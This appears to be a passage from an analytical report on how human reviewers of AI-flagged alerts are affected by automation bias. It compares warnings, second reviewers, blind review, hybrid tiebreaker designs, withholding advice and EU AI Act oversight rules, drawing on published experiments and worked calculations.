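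The first experiment involved 175 university students. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

| | AI wrong: errors by warned people | AI wrong: errors by others | AI right: errors by warned people | AI right: errors by others |
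|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (20% wrong) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 5% |
| Experiment 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| Experiment 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 5% | 3% |

(The last two columns cover samples with an equally close split on which the AI was right. Participants made almost no errors on the easier samples. "Others" had no information about errors.)

The warning reduced agreement with wrong advice in the first two experiments but barely changed it in the third, even though the second and third used the same wording. In the third experiment, people who never had the AI made errors on only 4% of the samples it got wrong. Any protection the warning gives is therefore unreliable and far from complete.

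Telling people how uncertain the system was did not make them noticeably more likely to reject correct advice. However, the task could hardly have revealed such an effect, because anyone who distrusted a correct recommendation could look at the cells in the image and see the right answer. By contrast, a reviewer who distrusts a correct recommendation may well escalate an ambiguous alert unnecessarily.

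Vicente and Matute's experiment gives some support to stating the error rate, but not to their conclusion that stressing it is better than stressing the accuracy rate. Students who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of the samples where the AI was wrong, which is between the results for those who read "20% wrong" and those who read neither. The difference between the two wordings was far from significant (p = 0.997 in the second half of the AI phase, the only part where the "20% wrong" group clearly did better than the students who read neither).

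The warning may help less when a system wrongly recommends closing an alert. In the second experiment, it cut errors from 35% to 15% when the AI wrongly called healthy samples diseased. When the AI wrongly called diseased samples healthy, which is closer to a wrong "close" recommendation, errors fell only from 24% to 19%. This difference may be due to chance, since neither the second nor the third experiment found a significant difference between the two kinds of error.

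Not knowing the AI's error rate doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In the first experiment, the students who read neither message followed the AI more than the warned group did, even though they later estimated its error rate more accurately. Their estimate was 22%, compared with the warned group's 27% and a true rate of 17%.

The AI's influence also persisted after the researchers switched it off in the third experiment. People who had used it without a warning still made its particular mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute read this as evidence that the warning helped, though they found no significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups. Whether or not the warning helped, reviewers may repeat the system's mistakes on alerts that arrive without a recommendation.

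### Doubt that leads to a check

The results of these experiments may differ partly because some participants could look things up. In the medical experiment, people could search the internet, and hedges reduced wrong agreement. The workers who predicted incomes and the participants who answered multiple-choice questions mostly had to rely on what they already knew, and knowing when to doubt the AI did not make them more accurate. The tasks differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation.

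However, being able to check a recommendation isn't enough to prevent wrong agreement. In the tissue experiments, the evidence was right under the recommendation, yet people who had read the warning in the third experiment still agreed with the AI about a third of the time when it was wrong. The warning was the same for all 60 samples, so it gave them no reason to look harder at the ten the AI got wrong.

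A message about missing evidence could do better on both counts, though none of these experiments tested one. If the screen for the card payment reads "the card's earlier purchases did not load", the reviewer knows what to open and what to look for. Some of the "not sure" explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues gave reasons for doubt, but they were as vague as "further research may be required to confirm this", which gives the reader nothing specific to check.

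A system can report only the gaps it detects. If a thief's purchases resemble the cardholder's, all the records will load and the recommendation to close the alert will appear with no message about missing evidence. Reviewers who are used to seeing such messages might take the lack of one to mean that everything has been checked.

The number of uncertainty messages also has to fit the time reviewers have. If an investigation takes ten minutes, investigating the 40 alerts marked 95% in the invented queue would take nearly seven hours and find two real cases. Investigating all 886 "close" recommendations would take almost 148 hours and find four. A team with three spare hours could investigate 18 of the 40 and expect to find about one real case. If the system instead showed uncertainty messages on 300 alerts, the team would have 36 seconds for each. In that time, a reviewer can ignore the message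 or escalate the alert to Tier 2, which would then have to do the ten-minute investigation.

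## Does a mandatory second reviewer catch the errors the first one accepts?

The usual argument for a second reviewer is that if each reviewer misses 20% of real cases, both will miss the same case only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which may not be true if both read the same recommendation.

In an open review, the second reviewer sees the recommendation and the first reviewer's decision, then confirms or changes that decision. In a blind review, the second reviewer sees neither. Teams can require a blind review of every alert or, to reduce the work, only of alerts where the first reviewer and the system disagree.

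### How a shared recommendation turns 4% into 20%

Suppose the system recommends closing 20% of real cases, as in the invented queue, and two reviewers work in separate rooms without seeing each other's decisions. The table shows three ways in which each of them could miss 20% of real cases:

| How both reviewers treat the recommendation | Missed when it is "escalate" | Missed when it is "close" | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
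|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Lean on it | 10% | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Always follow it | 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the second reviewer catches no additional errors, because both reviewers miss exactly the cases the system missed. Hiding the first reviewer's decision doesn't help unless the recommendation is also hidden from the second reviewer.

Even then, 4% is optimistic, because some real cases look harmless to almost everyone. Two reviewers who have never seen a recommendation will therefore usually share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. The same arithmetic applies to them, with "the alert looks harmless" in place of "the system recommends closing".

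The 4% also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose each of two independent reviewers misses 20% of real cases and escalates 10% of false alarms:

| Rule | Real cases missed | False alarms escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Escalate if either reviewer wants to | 4% | 19% |
| Escalate only if both want to | 36% | 1% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 10.4% | 2.8% |

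Two reviewers achieve the 4% miss rate only if either one can escalate an alert alone, and that rule nearly doubles the false alarms of a single reviewer. If both must agree to escalate, they miss more real cases than a single reviewer would. Adding a third reviewer and escalating on two votes reduces both kinds of error, but misses more than twice as many real cases as letting either of two reviewers escalate.

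### Two people watching the same automation

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated monitor failed to report, and to follow the monitor's instructions when other information contradicted them. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

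In the study, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons in response to gauges and a map. An automated monitor announced most events and indicated which button to press, but it did not announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. In the pairs, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems.

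Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and crew size made no significant difference to either figure. If one person misses about three in ten events, two equally watchful people working independently should together miss only about one in ten. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment was easily large enough to detect such an improvement.

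The events weren't hard to notice. In another experiment in the report, students doing the same tasks missed an average of 0.18 of six such events without a monitor and 2.44 with one.

The co-pilots had other work to do, and one who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot. A second alert reviewer who has a separate screen and records a separate decision might do better. But the experiment is good evidence that adding a second person helps little when both rely on the automation to catch problems.

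Skitka also tested some simpler remedies. Crews who learned about these specific errors in training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with the normal training. Neither telling crews that they must verify every instruction nor printing "Verify" next to each one helped significantly. None of these remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed.

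Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the responsibility, could explain why the second person adds so little. In two experiments, participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Even with the partners' results combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

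Loafing can cancel most of the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of failures, and loafing reduces that by a quarter, to 60%. Two independent reviewers who each miss 40% will both miss 16% of failures, which is only slightly better than the 20% missed by one person working alone.

Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs of them found more failures than one person did. A team could therefore score each reviewer's decisions separately and tell reviewers that it does so.

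People may also make less effort when the other checker is a machine. According to Gizmodo's *Study: Humans Slack Off When Working With Robots*, Cymek and colleagues later found that people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already checked them. Even the first reviewer of an alert is in this position, because the system has already examined it.

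Two reviewers seem to be more accurate when they check independently. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

### Hiding the first reviewer's decision

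The largest comparison of open and blind second review comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women screened between 2012 and 2014. For 34% of them, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. No AI took part, so the comparison concerns only the influence of a colleague.

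For women attending their first screening, Cooper and colleagues estimated how often the second reader recommended a recall:

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, decision visible | Second reader recalls, decision hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers who could see that the first reader had decided to recall a woman were about five percentage points more likely to recall her too. Seeing a decision not to recall made no difference. This may be because about 95% of women are not recalled, so second readers already expect that decision.

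When a second reader copies a recall, the case never goes to arbitration, where someone might have overturned it. With open reading, centres recalled 4.16% of women, and 20.6% of those recalled had cancer. With blind reading, they recalled 3.96%, and 22.1% had cancer. Both methods caught about 82% to 83% of cancers, counting those that appeared within three years of screening. Blind reading was associated with fewer unnecessary recalls but no clear increase in cancers found.

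This wasn't a randomised trial, and centres that blinded their readers may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy. Knowing that a colleague would see their decision may have influenced first readers, but the two groups may also have differed in experience or seen different patients. The pattern in recalls was similar in the six centres that used both arrangements, so differences between centres are less likely to explain all of the pattern.

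Blinding seems to have had a different benefit in the Netherlands. Cooper and colleagues describe a study of a Dutch programme that recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. Blind reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for open reading, but it also raised false recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. When the Dutch researchers later had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively, they found that blind reading would have caught 76% of cancers and open reading 73%. Blind reading with arbitration therefore caught no more cancers than open reading without it. A team that introduces blind review to catch more real cases could lose much of the benefit if its arbitrators close most of the disputed alerts.

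Blind second readers find cancers that the first reader missed, but they examine many mammograms to find each one. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. Blind second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer, compared with 21% of the women recalled by first readers. They found one additional cancer for about every 1,200 mammograms they examined.

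Some teams let the second reviewer choose whether to see the first decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) reports on a Scottish service where second readers started blind but could reveal the first reader's opinion. Four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test agreed with the same partners significantly more or less often when reading second than when reading first, which should not happen if nobody looked. Pairs also agreed more when the more experienced reader went first.

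The records don't show who revealed the decision, so the influence is only a reasonable inference. De Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected, but some pairs had read too few mammograms for a precise estimate. Pairs that agreed less created more work for the arbitrator. If junior reviewers also defer to senior ones in an alert queue, a senior reviewer would add more as the second reader than as the first.

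### A second person only when person and system disagree

Reading every alert twice doubles the work. Under the *hybrid confirmation tree*, one person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. In designs that show the AI's advice only on disagreement, the first reviewer reconsiders the case instead.

The accuracy of this method is easy to derive if all the judgements are independent. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *q* the chance that the AI is right. There are three ways to reach a correct decision:

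| What happens | Chance | If *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI are both right | *pq* | 63.8% |
| Person is right, AI is wrong, tiebreaker is right | *p*²(1 − *q*) | 8.4% |
| Person is wrong, AI is right, tiebreaker is right | *p*(1 − *p*)*q* | 15.9% |
| Correct decision | *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q* | 88.1% |

The person and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 32.5% of cases. The team therefore needs 1,325 human judgements per 1,000 alerts, and it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

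The closest arrangement without an AI is a majority vote in which a third person judges a case only if the first two disagree. With the same *p*, it is right 84.4% of the time and takes 2,375 judgements per 1,000 alerts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed six real datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree* and found that their method used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than such a vote and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

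In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the method with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The participants included dermatologists judging skin lesions, doctors identifying growths in colonoscopy videos, and lay people assessing hotel reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. For every case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with every possible pair of unaided human answers and calculated how often the result was right.

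The hybrid method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The share of cases that needed a tiebreaker ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews.

The advantage came from how people handled disagreement. When correct AI advice contradicted their own answer, people adopted it only 34% of the time. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend and didn't know what the AI had said, reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tiebreakers reached the correct answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the wrong advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time.

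The judgements were not independent, since tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The cases that mislead an AI evidently mislead many people too. With these tiebreaker figures, accuracy in the worked example drops from 88.1% to 84.1%, slightly below the AI's own 85%. The same example with AI advice, using the 34% and 80%, gives 80.0%. The hybrid method is still about four points ahead of AI advice, close to the difference that Berger and colleagues measured, but it is no longer more accurate than the AI alone.

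Even when the advice came with explanations, the hybrid method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people could identify fakes only 51% of the time, so having one break a tie was about as accurate as chance.

The tiebreaker's skill also mattered in datasets where people did better. In the five that allowed the comparison, a middling reviewer with a strong tiebreaker was 9.7 points more accurate than the same reviewer with AI advice, but 3.3 points less accurate with a weak tiebreaker. Since the tiebreaker sees only a minority of cases, Berger and colleagues suggest giving the job to senior staff.

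Nobody in these datasets worked in such a system, and the unaided participants did not know that researchers would later combine their judgements. A reviewer who knows that the automated system has judged the same alert, and that a senior colleague will settle any disagreement, might try less hard, as Cymek's participants did. A live trial would have to check whether the first decisions stay as accurate.

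### What happens when the system is wrong

The hybrid method protects less against the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the method was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people. It was more accurate than both when the AI was right, by 10.4 and 15.9 points respectively.

When the AI is wrong, the final decision can be right only if both people are right. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the case closes without a second review. If the first person is right, the tiebreaker may still reach the AI's wrong answer. The chance that both are right is *p*², where *p* is each person's chance of being right. In the worked example, that is 56%, compared with 75% for one person working alone.

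The AIs in the ten datasets were right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. But that comparison treats every mistake as equally serious. The table uses the invented queue of 1,000 alerts to show how the method can affect the number of missed cases. It uses the invented reviewer's own rates from the start of the report, and assumes that a second reviewer has the same rates and makes independent mistakes within each group of alerts.

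| Arrangement | Real cases caught, of 20 | Caught among the 4 wrongly marked "close" | False alarms escalated | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who sees the recommendation | 16 | 1 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Open second review of every alert | 16 to 17.7 | 1 to 1.8 | 88 to 127 | 2,000 |
| Blind second review of every alert | 18.4 | 3 | 169 | 2,000 |
| Blind tiebreaker on every disagreement | 16.4 | 1 | 76 | 1,103 |
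| Blind tiebreaker only when the system says "escalate" | 17.4 | 2 | 123 | 1,052 |

In the last three rows, the first reviewer doesn't see the recommendation either. When every alert gets a second review, one vote is enough to escalate it. The lower figures for open review assume that the second reviewer copies the first, and the higher figures assume that only the recommendation influences the second reviewer.

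The tiebreaker arrangement in the fourth row is the most accurate. About 92% of its decisions are correct, compared with 83% for blind review of every alert. But it catches only one of the four real cases that the system recommended closing, while an unaided reviewer would catch two and a pair of blind reviewers would catch three. The first reviewer and the system agree on closing 835 alerts, including two of the real cases, so those alerts never go to a tiebreaker.

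A team that chose its arrangement by overall accuracy would therefore pick the tiebreaker and miss two more real cases per 1,000 alerts than with blind review of every alert. However, catching those two cases takes 897 more judgements and leads to 93 more unnecessary escalations, and a team may not have the staff for that.

The last row shows a compromise. If the reviewer wants to escalate an alert that the system would close, the team escalates it. The team calls the tiebreaker only when the reviewer wants to close an alert that the system would escalate. Compared with using a tiebreaker on every disagreement, this catches one more real case and needs fewer judgements, but makes about 46 more unnecessary escalations. It still misses the two real cases that the reviewer and the system both close.

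In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues note that a team can also choose which kind of error its AI makes. If the system recommended escalation on weaker evidence, it would agree with the first reviewer to close fewer real cases, and more alerts would go to the tiebreaker. That would help with cases the system rates as slightly suspicious, but not with an attack it rates as entirely normal.

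In all ten datasets, the hybrid method detected a larger share of positive cases, such as cancers and deepfakes, than AI advice did, which gives some reason for optimism about missed cases. However, positive cases were common in several of these datasets (half of the deepfake videos were fake, for example), and the AIs made many false positives and many false negatives. A system that marks nearly nine in ten alerts "close" presents a different problem, because when it agrees with a reviewer, they have usually both chosen to close the alert.

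The method also helps less when the system and the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues calculated that if people's decisions are strongly correlated with each other's and with the machine's, the method can't be more accurate than both the machine alone and a human majority vote. A team should therefore measure how often its reviewers make the same errors as the system before relying on the 88.1% in the formula.

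### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system. Awareness is a modest requirement, since Skitka's crews followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias but still followed an average of 2.59 out of six.

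The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text reproduced in *Article 14 human oversight*. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm.

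The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

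The word "separately" suggests independent judgements, but the rule doesn't expressly forbid the second verifier from seeing the first one's conclusion. Both verifiers also know that the system proposed the match they are checking. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, the two together could let through 4% if their errors were independent, and up to 20% if they made the same errors. An organisation could get closer to 4% by showing each verifier several similar faces without marking the one the system chose.

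The rule protects people from wrongful identification because both reviewers must confirm a match. It can't reduce the number of people the system fails to recognise, since those cases never reach a reviewer.

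## When does withholding advice cost more than it protects?

Hiding recommendations protects reviewers from the wrong ones, but reviewers also lose the correct ones and any time the advice saves. A rough calculation shows which effect is larger.

Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right. When the recommendation is right, seeing it raises reviewers' accuracy by *g*. When it is wrong, seeing it lowers their accuracy by *h*. A mistake costs *L* on an alert with a right recommendation and *M* on an alert with a wrong one, and the advice saves review time worth *t* per alert. On an average alert, showing the advice therefore prevents mistakes worth *agL*, saves *t* and causes mistakes worth (1 − *a*)*hM*. Withholding costs more than it protects when

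a·g·L + t > (1 − a)·h·M.

Suppose 90% of the recommendations are right, and the advice saves no time. Right recommendations raise reviewers' accuracy by 8 percentage points, and wrong ones lower it by 40. Showing the advice then prevents 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 mistakes per alert and causes 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040, so if all mistakes are equally harmful, the team should show it. If mistakes on wrongly advised alerts are five times as harmful as the others, the weighted harm rises to 0.200 and the team should hide the advice. The benefit and harm are equal when those mistakes are 1.8 times as harmful as the others.

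Earlier experiments give similar break-even points. In the 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *a* was 0.75, and the published averages put *g* at about 0.32 and *h* at 0.41. Showing the advice was therefore better unless the mistakes it caused were more than 2.4 times as harmful as those it prevented. For the full AI output in the DeepMind fact-checking study, the break-even ratio is about 1.4. Missing an attack is usually far more than 2.4 times as bad as making an unnecessary escalation, so advice that improves accuracy can easily do more harm than good.

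If reviewers accepted advice only when it improved their decisions, *h* would be zero. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) finds that advising such reviewers on every case is optimal if resolving disagreements with the system takes them no time or effort.

### Separate answers for "close" and "escalate"

Because a missed case usually costs more than a wasted escalation, a team should apply the rule to each kind of recommendation separately. For the invented reviewer from the start of the report, the results per 1,000 alerts are:

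| | "Close" recommendations | "Escalate" recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are right | 882 of 886 | 16 of 114 |
| Mistakes prevented by showing them | 30 wasted escalations | 2 missed cases |
| Mistakes caused by showing them | 1 missed case | 20 wasted escalations |
| Better to show them if a missed case is | less than 30 times as bad as a wasted escalation | more than 10 times as bad |

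If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, the team should show both "escalate" and "close" recommendations. If it is 100 times as bad, the team should hide only the "close" recommendations, even though they are right 99.5% of the time. The "escalate" recommendations are still worth showing, although six out of seven are wrong.

The figure of 30 is unreliable because it is based on a single missed case. If wrong advice had led the reviewer to miss two real cases instead of one, the break-even point would be 15, and the team should hide "close" recommendations even at a ratio of 19. A real team would need to see many wrongly cleared cases before it could estimate the break-even point with any confidence.

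### When there isn't time for every alert

Review time affects the answer more than any other term in the rule. This example uses the same queue of 1,000 alerts, with 20 real cases, but different invented rates for the reviewers. Without advice, they spend eight minutes on each alert and catch 85% of real cases. With advice, they spend three minutes on each alert and catch 95% of the 16 real cases that the system correctly flags, but only 25% of the four that it wrongly clears.

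| Review time available | Found without advice | Found with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| 60 hours | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| 100 hours | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| 134 hours (enough for everything) | 17.0 | 16.2 |

In 60 hours, reviewers without advice can check only 450 randomly chosen alerts, while reviewers with advice finish the whole queue in 50 hours. A full review without advice takes 133 hours, and reviewers find more cases without advice only if they have at least 127 hours.

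In the rule, *t* is the value of the time saved. A fully staffed team can value five minutes at the reviewer's wage. A team that can't finish its queue should value them by the real cases it could find in that time, about 0.011 per alert here. The advice's effect on judgement makes reviewers miss 0.0008 more real cases per alert, so the time saved is worth 13 times as much as the protection from withholding the advice.

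However, the comparison is unfair to withholding, because a team that hides recommendations from reviewers can still use them to decide which alerts to review first. With 60 hours, its options include:

| Arrangement | Real cases found |
|---|---|
| Hide all advice, review in random order | 7.7 |
| Hide all advice, review alerts marked "escalate" first | 14.9 |
| Show all advice | 16.2 |
| Show "escalate" and review those alerts first, hide "close" | 16.8 |

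Sorting the alerts recovers most of what random order loses. The last arrangement does best because reviewers catch fewer wrong "close" recommendations per minute when the advice is on the screen. They catch 25% in three minutes with the advice (about 8% per minute) and 85% in eight minutes without it (about 11% per minute). Under this arrangement, reviewers leave more than half of the "close" alerts unexamined but examine the rest properly.

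That result depends on reviewers catching 85% of the cases the system wrongly clears, which is optimistic. If unaided reviewers caught fewer than two-thirds of them, reviewers would find more cases per minute with the advice shown.

The example also assumes that advice saves five of the eight minutes, which is more than the experiments suggest. Seeing a score made the retailer's fraud analysts 25% faster in 2021. With a saving of that size, a team that showed all the advice would find 9.7 cases in 60 hours if it reviewed alerts in random order, or 15.7 if it started with those marked "escalate". That is less than one case more than the 14.9 it would find by sorting the queue and hiding all the advice. Sorting the queue and hiding only the "close" recommendations would still find the most cases, 16.6.

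### Radiologists who gained nothing on average

Advice can even slow people down. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. The experiment also varied whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the answer key.

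The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. It also added about seven seconds, or 4%, to a reading of just over two and a half minutes. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by about 5%, so they did have something to contribute.

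The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability near zero or one, and less accurate when it gave one in the middle. Advice also helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been nearly certain that the condition was absent. A team should therefore apply the rule separately at different levels of confidence, because a single value of *g* or *h* for the whole queue would average over these differences.

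To explain the harm, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds with advice = constant + b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log odds).

A radiologist who updated correctly would give a weight of one both to their own evidence (*d*) and to whatever the AI's evidence added to it (*b*), with a constant of zero. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.29 and *d* was 1.10, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the correct weight. But they also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

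These errors don't cancel out. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 10%. The AI's output would normally multiply the odds by nine, but in this case it reflects only what the radiologist has already seen, so the right answer is still 10%. With a *b* of 0.29, and leaving the model's other terms aside, the radiologist would move to 17%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general model around the same error, in which the overlap between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether advice improves or impairs decisions.

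The result also suggests giving reviewers information that the system doesn't have, such as the clinical history, instead of hiding the advice.

### Letting the system decide the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each X-ray, given the AI's probability: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees that probability. They valued radiologists' time at $4 a minute and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

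When a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the best arrangement left almost every case to the AI. At much higher costs, it involved radiologists in about half of the decisions for one condition and a tenth for the other, in most cases without showing them the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should work separately from the AI rather than with its assistance.

They acknowledge that radiologists who received only the difficult cases might change how hard they worked. The calculation also assumes the radiologists' biases are fixed, though training might reduce them. If radiologists had correctly updated their judgments using the AI's estimate, the best arrangement would have shown it to them in nearly every case they handled, except where leaving it out saved time.

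Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested such arrangements in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which asked online participants to judge whether statements were true with help from GPT-4o. They first measured how often people were right at each probability the AI could show. They used this curve to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested all five. The plan for this second stage, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements in each design.

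The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. When people decided every claim, showing the AI's probability was significantly better than hiding it. A signal with three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did about as well as the exact number. When the AI decided the claims it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing people the AI's probability made no detectable difference.

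People put in less effort when they saw confident AI advice, but that loss was small compared with the value of the information. So for this task, if a person must decide every case, that is a reason to show them the confident advice. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether uncertain advice does harm, but showing it had little benefit in either, so a team loses little by hiding it.

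The researchers estimate that if the newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some claims to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They based this estimate on the original participants' behaviour and did not rerun the experiment.

The main obstacle to using this design in an alert queue is that half of the wrong "close" recommendations in the earlier confidence example had a confidence of 99.8%. Automatically closing confident alerts would lose those two cases, and hiding only the uncertain advice would not help reviewers find them.

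Choosing a cut-off for automatic closure is also difficult. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method that uses experts' judgements of a sample of AI outputs to decide which outputs can skip human review while keeping errors below a limit. Simpler rules that released answers without review if they had consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of tasks.

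An alert team needs a limit on the share of real cases that the system closes. Even a guaranteed error rate may not provide one, because all 886 "close" recommendations in the invented queue would easily meet a 5% error limit.

### When disagreeing carries a penalty

Withholding advice makes more sense if reviewers follow it partly because they fear the consequences of overruling it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who personally faces an extra penalty, such as an audit or criticism from a superior, for a mistake made by going against the recommendation.

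With a missed case at 19 units and a wasted escalation at one, the cut-off for escalating is 5%, as in the Bayesian example. If a reviewer also suffers one unit of personal cost for a wasted escalation that contradicts the system, their cut-off on alerts marked "close" becomes

(1 + 1) / (1 + 19 + 1) = 9.5%.

This reviewer will close an alert that they think is 7% likely to be a real case, with the recommendation already counted as evidence. Closing it has an expected loss to the organisation of 0.07 × 19 = 1.33 units, compared with 0.93 for escalating it. The penalty does no harm outside the range from 5% to 9.5%, because the reviewer would make the same decision without it. A similar penalty for missing a case that the system recommended escalating would push the cut-off below 5% and cause unnecessary escalations.

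If the system makes no recommendation, the reviewer has nothing to contradict and the cut-off returns to 5%, but the reviewer also loses the information a recommendation would have provided. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest withholding advice when the system is least certain, since the reviewer then loses the least information. Another option in their model is to make a particular recommendation less often if people are reluctant to overrule it. In an alert queue, the system would need stronger evidence before it recommended closing an alert.

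The radiologists' trouble with middling probabilities is consistent with this advice, but it isn't evidence of a penalty for overriding recommendations, because Agarwal and colleagues traced it to double counting. If fear of blame is the problem, a manager could also stop asking reviewers to justify overrides, which would remove the penalty without hiding any recommendations.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and the researchers randomly varied which recommendation algorithm helped them. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than unaided participants or any of the algorithms alone. The experiment supports designing advice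 around how people respond to it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding advice.

### What reviewers can infer from a blank

If a team worried about missed cases showed only "escalate" recommendations and left the space blank for other alerts, as it might, reviewers would soon learn that a blank means "close". McLaughlin and Spiess's 2024 framework allows for this problem by letting decisions made when the algorithm shows nothing differ from those made without an algorithm. They also assume that a recommendation only moves people towards the recommended decision, but warn that this can fail if the algorithm gives recommendations only for bad candidates.

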